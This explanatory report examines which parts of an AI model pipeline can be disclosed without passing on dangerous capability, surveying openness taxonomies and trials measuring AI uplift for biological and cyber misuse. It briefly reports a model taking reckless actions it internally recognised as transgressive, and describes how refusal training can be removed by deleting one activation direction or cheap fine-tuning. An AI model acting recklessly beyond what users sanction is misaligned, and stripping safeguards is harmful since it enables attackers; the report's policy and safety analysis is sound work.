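# Which parts of an AI model can be disclosed without passing on dangerous capability

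## What a model pipeline produces and what it means to disclose a part

Companies build a large AI model in steps, from collecting text to testing the finished system, and each step produces something they can publish or withhold separately. These products are usually called *artifacts*. People argue most about the weights, the learned numbers that, run with ordinary software, are the working model. Other artifacts include datasets, training code, models that score answers, filters that block harmful requests, test results, and tools for looking inside the model.

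A developer whose finished model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems must decide which of the pipeline's products to publish. The US AI company Anthropic faced this decision in June 2026 with a model it released in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, a public report on how it had tested them, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work, meaning that they would do better with the model than with what they already had. Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for earlier models, that the model still fell short of the level of help needed for novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September update, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company explained that at the lower level, which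 both versions had reached, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

Anthropic decided separately how much of each part to disclose. It kept the weights private. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that catch requests about biology, chemistry and hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer restrictions, only to vetted partners that defend critical software. It published test results in a document of more than 300 pages but wrote only a few paragraphs about the training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are again two forms of one underlying model, and organizations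 doing security or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted form.

Other developers publish nearly everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released their models' weights, data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. Most of the team works at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and their models are far weaker than Anthropic's, so publishing this material carried much less risk. Their paper makes it easy to see what each step of a pipeline produces.

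### From raw text to a deployed model

The first step is data collection. Ettinger and colleagues gathered and cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from web pages, scientific PDFs and other sources, then assembled a training mix of about 6 trillion. They published both the pool and the mix. The mix reveals more about the model because it shows the proportions used in training and which documents appeared more than once. Developers also write filters at this stage, which are programs that remove duplicates and junk. Filters can also remove hazardous documents so that the model never learns from them. Data collection therefore produces datasets, filters and usually some documentation that describes the data without containing it.

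In the next stage, pre-training, the developer has a neural network predict the next token again and again, adjusting the weights each time to make the predictions slightly better. This took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights. Most of that time was spent on the broad mix, followed by a shorter round on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then another on long documents. The result is a base model, which has most of the final model's knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Pre-training also leaves the developer with the training code, logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

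Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and code, a program can often score an answer by checking it, and much of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning works that way. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers. During post-training, most commercial developers also teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A version trained to follow instructions without refusing is called a helpful-only model, and it is a separate artifact with its own weights.

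Evaluation produces test questions, scores, transcripts of the model at work and a written report, and it can also produce new weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, a US AI company, decided to publish the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned versions of both models (trained them further) to comply with harmful requests, then ran its dangerous-capability tests on those versions. They gave no new uplift on weapons and hacking tasks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A laboratory that runs the same test on a much stronger model may well create a version more dangerous than the product itself.

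A developer can deploy a model without handing over the weights by running it on servers and letting people send requests. The developer can then add safety classifiers, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as allowed or harmful. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. The classifiers are separate artifacts from the main model, and so are the rules and examples the developer used to train them.

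Interpretability work, the study of what goes on inside a model, can happen at any point once the model has weights. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of features that a person may be able to understand. The findings are a separate artifact from the tool, and anyone can read and use them without having it. For example, Anthropic reported from its own interpretability analyses that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goal while internally representing those actions as transgressive.

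### Capability, means and information

An artifact can convey a dangerous capability itself, a means of obtaining it, or only information about it.

The weights of a model like Mythos 5, without safeguards, convey the dangerous capability. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can have the model carry out a harmful task. They don't need to know how Anthropic built the model, and may not need to know much about the task either. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. They asked in the evening and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

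A training dataset with its recipe is a means of building or changing a model. It does nothing dangerous by itself, but it shortens the work. Olmo 3 is a harmless example with known costs. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole run for their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, or roughly $2.75 million at market prices. That figure mostly covers applying the best recipe they had. Somebody who downloads the data and code skips most of the research behind the recipe but still has to pay for the computing. A recipe for a model that excels at designing pathogens would save just as much work, and that saving would be dangerous.

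People can learn what a model can do from its test results. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Claude model did so only twice in several hundred attempts. An attacker cannot break into anything with that number, but does learn that current AI can write such exploits, which may be useful. Bostrom (2011), a philosopher, calls this an idea hazard in *Information Hazards*, his catalogue of the ways true information can lead to harm. For example, just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. He also describes an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to the most potent ones. Someone looking for a way to do damage has a huge number of options to search through,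 and a well-publicized warning can narrow the search.

Many artifacts convey more than one of these. Weights are also a means, because changing an existing model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one. A test report can also be a means. Carlini and colleagues described a setup for Mythos Preview that used a sealed-off machine, a short prompt asking for a security vulnerability, and a ranking of files so that the model began with those most likely to contain one. A reader could copy this fairly simple procedure, but would need a comparable model to run it on. So it matters what else the recipient has, and how much the artifact adds to what is already available (its marginal risk).

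### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that only sells access to a model can later withdraw that model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already have.

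Removing weights from the main download sites does little once people have them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites the French company Mistral, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Open-weight models are also harder to repair, because a fix reaches only those who choose to install it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines by the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional, in that a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one.

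This claim is slightly too strong for the very largest models. They are too large to run on a hobbyist's laptop and tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can receive takedown requests. That might slow their spread, but it would not stop a well-funded group with its own machines.

Information is just as hard to take back, though it can become less dangerous with time. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and they withheld the details of those. They did explain, step by step, how an attacker could use a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD to crash machines running it, because a patch was already available. The same explanation would have been far more useful to an attacker before the patch. Weights can also become less dangerous with time, at least in principle.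 Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to open today may become less risky as defenses improve.

A developer can also give people access without publishing anything, and can later revoke it. Structured access means letting chosen people use an artifact under conditions. For example, Thinking Machines runs a service called Tinker, in which customers fine-tune a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers get much of what they would want from the weights, and the company can watch for misuse and cut someone off.

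### What secrecy costs

Withholding an artifact from attackers also withholds it from everyone else, and the most immediate loss is that outsiders cannot check what the developer tells them. Carlini and colleagues concede this about their own report, which refers to serious flaws without naming the software. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of many of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the full text. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, but once the text is released, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that they had that exact document in April. They promised to release each document no later than 135 days after telling the software's maintainers. Until then, readers can be sure that some document exists but have to take its contents on trust.

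Researchers who have a model's weights may still need its training data to interpret their results. Ettinger and colleagues describe this problem in reinforcement learning research, where academics had been testing training methods on open-weight models with undisclosed training data. The academics could not rule out that this data included the test questions. If it did, a method could seem to work when it did not, and meaningless rewards could raise scores as much as correct ones.

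Safety research suffers too. According to Thinking Machines, researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. For example, they found that deleting a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove its refusals. Attackers can use this finding too, but developers who rely on refusals presumably want to know about it.

When a developer withholds a model, defenders also go without it. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, without selling the model. A security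 team outside the group could read the 244-page card but could not use the model to check its own code. By August Anthropic was widening access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the successor model was available through the company's security product and that a $35 million fund would help secure open-source software.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the idea is valuable.

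A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks without publishing weights. NTIA notes that companies with closed models can still document how they trained and tested them, and Casper and colleagues argue that openness about methods and evaluations matters for safety research alongside open weights. But readers who cannot run the model have to trust the developer's documentation. That dependence may grow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already caused several serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging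 Face, the main site for sharing open models.

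## How openness taxonomies sort the parts of a model

People often call a model "open" when its developer has published the weights and little else. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several taxonomies that describe releases more precisely. Most of these researchers wanted to help scientists reproduce one another's work, or to stop companies from claiming to be more open than they are. They were not trying to measure danger, so a developer with a hazardous model can use the taxonomies to list its options but needs another basis for choosing among them.

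### From a single scale to separate parts

In February 2023 Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face proposed a gradient of release to replace the choice between open and closed. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists its six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (which lets other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The gradient drew attention to the options between the two extremes, but a single scale has trouble ranking mixed cases. A company that publishes its training data and keeps the weights private is not simply more or less open than one that does the reverse.

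Basdevant and colleagues wrote up a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. They divide a model into datasets, code and weights. In their scheme, the rest of the system consists of the user interface and other product features above the model, and the computing infrastructure below it. They treat documentation, licensing and safeguards separately, as attributes that any of these components can have. The license on a model's weights, for example, is an attribute of that component.

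They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system, because judging whether a request is harmful requires context that a model on its own lacks. This poses a problem for open weights, since whoever downloads them builds the rest of the system and can leave out the safeguards.

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, goes further and gives each component its own spectrum of openness. It lists eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and the people who do the work. Data, for instance, ranges from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through image collections that are free only for noncommercial use, to private medical records. Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds to each user's request,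 while OpenAI and Google keep theirs secret.

Compute and people are not artifacts in the sense used here, because nobody can upload them to a website. They still affect what a recipient can do with the artifacts. Nobel and colleagues point out that export controls on advanced chips can make published weights nearly useless to someone who has no other way to run them.

### Ranking releases by completeness

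*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) was intended as a standard that developers could be held to. It separates two ideas that people often conflate when they call a model "open". Completeness is how many of the products of development are available, and openness is whether each one comes with a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. The framework lists 17 components, two of them optional, and sorts them into three classes.

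| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model (the entry class) | Final weights, architecture, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus evaluation data, supporting tools, and the code for training, running and evaluating the model |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus training datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper |

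A component generally counts only if its license is open. BLOOM, a language model that anyone can download, fails because its license restricts some uses. Training datasets are an exception and may carry any license or none. Developers classify their own models, and others can dispute the result.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applies a stricter, all-or-nothing test. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights and code on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. It also requires detailed information about the training data, but developers may withhold data they cannot legally share. Nobel and colleagues incorrectly record the definition as requiring openly licensed training data.

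### Why completeness is a poor guide to hazard

Suppose Anthropic published a research paper on Mythos 5, all of its test results and all of its training code, but not the weights. The model would not qualify for any class in the Model Openness Framework. It would earn Class III if Anthropic instead published the weights without safeguards, along with the architecture and the short documents listed in the table, all under open licenses. Only the second release would hand over a working model that can help with biological and cyber attacks.

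The lowest class includes what someone needs to use the model, so moving from no class to the lowest class can pass on most of the dangerous capability. The higher classes mostly add what scientists need to check the developer's claims and rebuild the model. That material can also carry risks, especially if the training data is hazardous.

Reversing the ranking would not produce a hazard scale either, because hazard depends on what the model can do. Olmo 3 was released with nearly all its components and is far less dangerous than the weights of Mythos 5 would be alone. White and colleagues acknowledge that their classes ignore capability, and they put safety and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) outside the framework's scope. Publishing weights with little else had become the norm, and they wanted developers to add the rest. Their ordering makes sense for that purpose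 and is a problem only if somebody reads the class as a safety rating.

Some of the framework's requirements would make a cautious developer release material it has reason to withhold. Even in Class III, a developer that reports results from its own custom benchmark must publish the benchmark in full. Taken literally, this rule would require a company that had written a private test of bioweapons knowledge to release the questions. Class I requires checkpoints from key stages of training, which could include weights saved before any training to refuse requests.

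A license that forbids weapons work would also disqualify a model. Leaving out that restriction probably reduces safety only slightly, because license terms are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the license prohibited it.

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose ranking releases by safety instead. A developer would publish weights only after showing that the risks were manageable. If a model's risks exceeded the safety threshold but the model was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for sensitive data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they couldn't obtain the weights.

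Özcan and colleagues think current practice is badly inconsistent. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues concede, those benchmarks do not measure the risk Anthropic was worried about, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Their proposal leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to government safety institutes and outside experts, and it deals almost entirely with weights.

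### Which part, and who gets it

A developer has to make independent choices about which parts of a model to release and, for each part, who may have it and on what terms. Nobel and colleagues' appendix surveys ten well-known models, and four of the components they checked show how widely these choices vary.

| Part | Public, permissive license | Public with restrictions, or only partly public | Private |
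|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3, DeepSeek R1, Nemotron-4, Grok 1 | Gemma 3, Llama 4 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o4-mini, Grok 4.1 |
| Training code | Nemotron-4 | None | The other nine |
| Training data | None | Nemotron-4 | The other nine |
| Ongoing logs and performance records | None | None | All ten |

Six of the ten developers' releases include weights, but only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 comes with training code and part of its data. Commercial and legal worries explain this pattern better than fear of misuse, which would lead a developer to guard the weights first. Mistral, for example, said that competition prevented it from sharing details of its training data, and authors have sued OpenAI over copyrighted text. The same company can also choose differently for different parts and models. xAI published the weights of Grok 1 but not those of Grok 4.1, and it publishes Grok's system prompts.

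The survey records only whether a part is public, so it misses arrangements in between, such as Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos 5 and Thinking Machines' Tinker service. Such a table would not distinguish a model that selected companies use every day from one that nobody outside the developer has used.

Publishing a component also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the earlier gradient by separating availability from accessibility. Accessibility depends on whether people can afford to run a component (resourcing), whether they have the skills and tools to operate it (technical usability), and whether it does what they need (utility).

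An example of resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published. Even with the weights stored at reduced precision, running it required at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025. At the original precision and with the longest inputs, it needed twelve, or about $300,000, not counting servers. People could rent the hardware for much less up front. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

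A closed model with a free chat page can be more accessible to an amateur attacker than a huge open-weight model, because it doesn't require the hardware or skill needed to run one. The original gradient tends to hide this possibility. The company running the chat page, however, can still watch for misuse and block accounts. A well-funded group could easily afford the $300,000, so availability matters much more than ease of use for the most capable attackers.

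### Artifacts without a clear place

Several artifacts that bear on misuse fit poorly into these taxonomies. Basdevant and colleagues list reward models separately and suggest that sharing them could help others build safer models. White and colleagues do not list them. In their taxonomy, the code that trains a reward model would fall under training code and the human preferences it learns from under datasets, but the reward model's weights have no obvious category.

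Safety classifiers are placed even less consistently. Basdevant and colleagues call them "safeguard models", such as Meta's Llama Guard, and treat them as an attribute of the system. Nobel and colleagues put content filters under operational controls, but put safety middleware, which also filters prompts and answers, under the application layer. The same classifier could reasonably go in either category. White and colleagues exclude components used to serve a model to its users, which would seem to rule out most classifiers. Yet a developer can publish a classifier while withholding the main model.

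None of the three lists has an entry for sparse autoencoders. Basdevant and colleagues mention interpretability only as a kind of research that open weights make possible.

The most serious gap is that none of these taxonomies clearly separates weights with safeguards from weights without them. Nobel and colleagues treat weights as one component and place releases along its spectrum mainly by license. White and colleagues distinguish final weights from intermediate ones saved earlier in training. Basdevant and colleagues come closest, because they separate pretrained weights from "aligned" weights, which have had further training on how to answer and when to refuse. A helpful-only model fits neither description, since it has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The distinction may matter little in practice once weights are public, because Basdevant and colleagues report that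 a malicious user can break current alignment methods with very cheap additional training.

### What each part adds to safety, and what it costs

Nobel and colleagues consider safety component by component, mostly through examples. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. Investigators could use the training data to check whether the car had learned from enough night scenes and enough people like her, and the weights and system prompts to study how it made decisions. They might learn from the logs whether the car detected her at all, mistook her for a shadow, or braked too late. Outside researchers with access to the testing tools and enough computing power to run them might have found the fault before the accident.

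This is a good argument for giving investigators access, but it does not show that everyone needs the same access. An accident investigator could examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement. The case is also about an accident, where the developer and the public both want to find the fault. With deliberate misuse, some readers of the published material will be looking for faults to exploit.

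Nobel and colleagues consider releasing weights the most acute risk because it is irreversible. Published data can expose medical records and private photographs. Published safety tools can help the people they are meant to stop. For example, someone making deepfakes can run them through an open detector and adjust them until they pass. The messaging service Signal publishes most of its code but keeps its spam detection private for the same reason.

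They also warn that error logs and performance metrics could help attackers find a system's weak points, but their evidence for this is weaker. They cite an experiment in which attackers exploited the confidence scores that a system returned with its answers. An attacker can query such a system repeatedly and watch the score change, which is much more useful than reading an average score in a report.

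### How policy defines openness

Nobel and colleagues' main complaint about policy is that governments equate openness with open weights. NTIA's 2024 report dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models but, they argue, more or less treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. They note one exception, a 2024 report in which a bipartisan task force in the US House of Representatives recognized that developers can open some parts of a model and keep others closed.

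They worry that lawmakers who see openness as all or nothing will be tempted to ban it altogether. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They read it as requiring safety commitments that no developer of a frontier open-weight model could keep after release.

For dangerous capability, though, the focus on weights is easier to defend than Nobel and colleagues allow. Weights let a stranger run the model, and they themselves rank weights as the gravest risk. Özcan and colleagues deliberately use the term "open-weight" because access to weights lets people repurpose a model. The complaint is stronger when a government rewards openness, since a company can then earn the reward by publishing weights while withholding the data and code that outsiders need to check its work.

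The European Union's AI Act comes close to this. It excuses developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They do not have to publish the training data, only a summary of it. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice, issued in July 2025, acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release and encourages them to add safeguards beforehand.

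When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules that same month, the United States had no comparable legal definition and no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models. President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's order on safety standards and reporting for advanced AI in January 2025.

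## How to tell whether a release transfers dangerous capability

To judge how dangerous a release would be, a developer has to estimate its *uplift*. For a given actor attempting a given harmful task:

> uplift = chance of success with the artifact and the baseline − chance of success with the baseline alone

The baseline is everything the actor could already use, such as search engines, textbooks and existing AI models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, define uplift in much the same way, with public tools as the baseline. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

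An artifact's uplift depends on the actor and the baseline. The numbers in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much uplift can vary.

| Chance of success | Internet only | Internet and an existing open-weight model | Internet and the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Trained biologist | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Funded team | 70% | 72% | 80% |

Compared with the internet alone, the new model adds 3 percentage points for the novice, 25 for the biologist and 10 for the team. Compared with the existing open-weight model, it adds 1, 15 and 8. Measured as a ratio, uplift is largest for the novice (fourfold over the internet) and smallest for the team. The difference is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who would try gives the expected number of extra successes.

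A single probability also hides differences between actors. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mostly information and troubleshooting but still lack laboratory skill. An organized group can pool its members' skills to act on the same information. States may gain little relative to their already high capability, but they have the specialists and laboratories to make even a small improvement matter.

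### Trials at a desk

The first controlled trials, two of which Chan and colleagues describe, found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, a US research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. Gupta and colleagues note that RAND tested only 15 teams, using models from the summer of 2023. Both results were published in 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest.

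In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tests on subjects such as virology and molecular biology. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who could program, worked only one way. People working with AI could consult several leading models and had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those working without AI could search the web, with AI summaries turned off.

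AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after statistical adjustment, which is a little more than a threefold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may make the novices look better than they were. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help they could have.

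These were mostly questions with known answers. Gupta and colleagues set a task closer to the real threat, asking 527 non-experts to write complete attack plans. Some worked with a search engine, some with an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded each plan at least four times without knowing whether AI had helped. The team counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

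The same study shows why a frightening answer from a model is poor evidence of uplift. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans, yet chemistry did not meet the standard for material uplift, presumably because people with only a search engine had produced plans nearly as good. But the standard is also strict, since an improvement of 9% of the scale would not meet it, and neither would one that appeared only when people revised a plan.

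There is less evidence on experts. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic asked ten PhD chemists to work separately on a problem involving a novel chemical agent. Seven had a version of Claude Mythos 5 without refusal training and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, and the participants generally felt the model had made up for expertise they lacked. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result considerably.

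Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. This suggests that AI can erase a specialist's advantage, at least when the task is only to produce a design. All six teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much it helped them. Graders gave an untested estimate that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

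*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts are more important to study than novices, because AI will give experts dangerous capabilities first. That seems plausible for the weapons that are hardest to make, and it makes the lack of large expert trials a serious problem.

### Trials in a laboratory

Someone who plans an attack well may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot test of practical skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria and make the bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one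 of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear by chance about one time in four.

After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, although its results for the two attempts add up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so even the correct totals would not show what people could do without that help. The pilot was more informative about how AI advice goes wrong. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

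The largest laboratory trial so far is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

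The tasks imitated rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a virus that is widely used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). By this measure, uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

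The AI group did better on parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

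Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would finish with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

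### Why desk and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues did not. Both trials used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. However, Zhang and colleagues set desk tasks, which end when the participant gives an answer, while Hong and colleagues set laboratory work, where a workflow fails if any essential step fails.

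AI raised success in cell culture by about a quarter. If it had no effect on the other steps, and the steps were independent, it would have raised the completion rate for the whole workflow from 6.6% to about 8.3%, so roughly one more person in a group of 77 would have completed it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also have trouble using the information the models provide. Experts write the questions in biology tests, using the right technical terms, but a novice at the bench may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

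Biosecurity researchers often call this kind of practical know-how tacit knowledge, and many count on it as a barrier to bioweapons. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge explains most of the result. In November 2026 they and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the step of choosing the right DNA pieces from a set of 17, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

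According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct pieces. But many also requested extra pieces, and some then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, some failures that looked like clumsy laboratory work probably began with bad advice from an AI model. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

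Jia, Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, a task that was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. But the later tasks were much harder for both groups, and no trial has yet shown that better AI advice enables novices to complete them.

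### What a null result can rule out

When nearly everyone fails with or without help, a trial has a *floor effect*, and differences between the groups become hard to see. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but their trial had only nine successes in total, which left it with low statistical power. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, such as a rise from 6.6% without AI to about 12% with it.

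The result is more reassuring about large effects, because the researchers would almost certainly have seen it if AI had raised completion by the 20 points or so they planned for. The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem because volunteers without AI could do too much of the task. A useful task has to be hard without AI but possible with it, and researchers can't easily tell which tasks qualify until they try them on people.

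Other features of these trials could make the estimate too high or too low. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a working laboratory and its supplies, which a lone attacker would have to obtain. But their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A determined attacker might well practice more.

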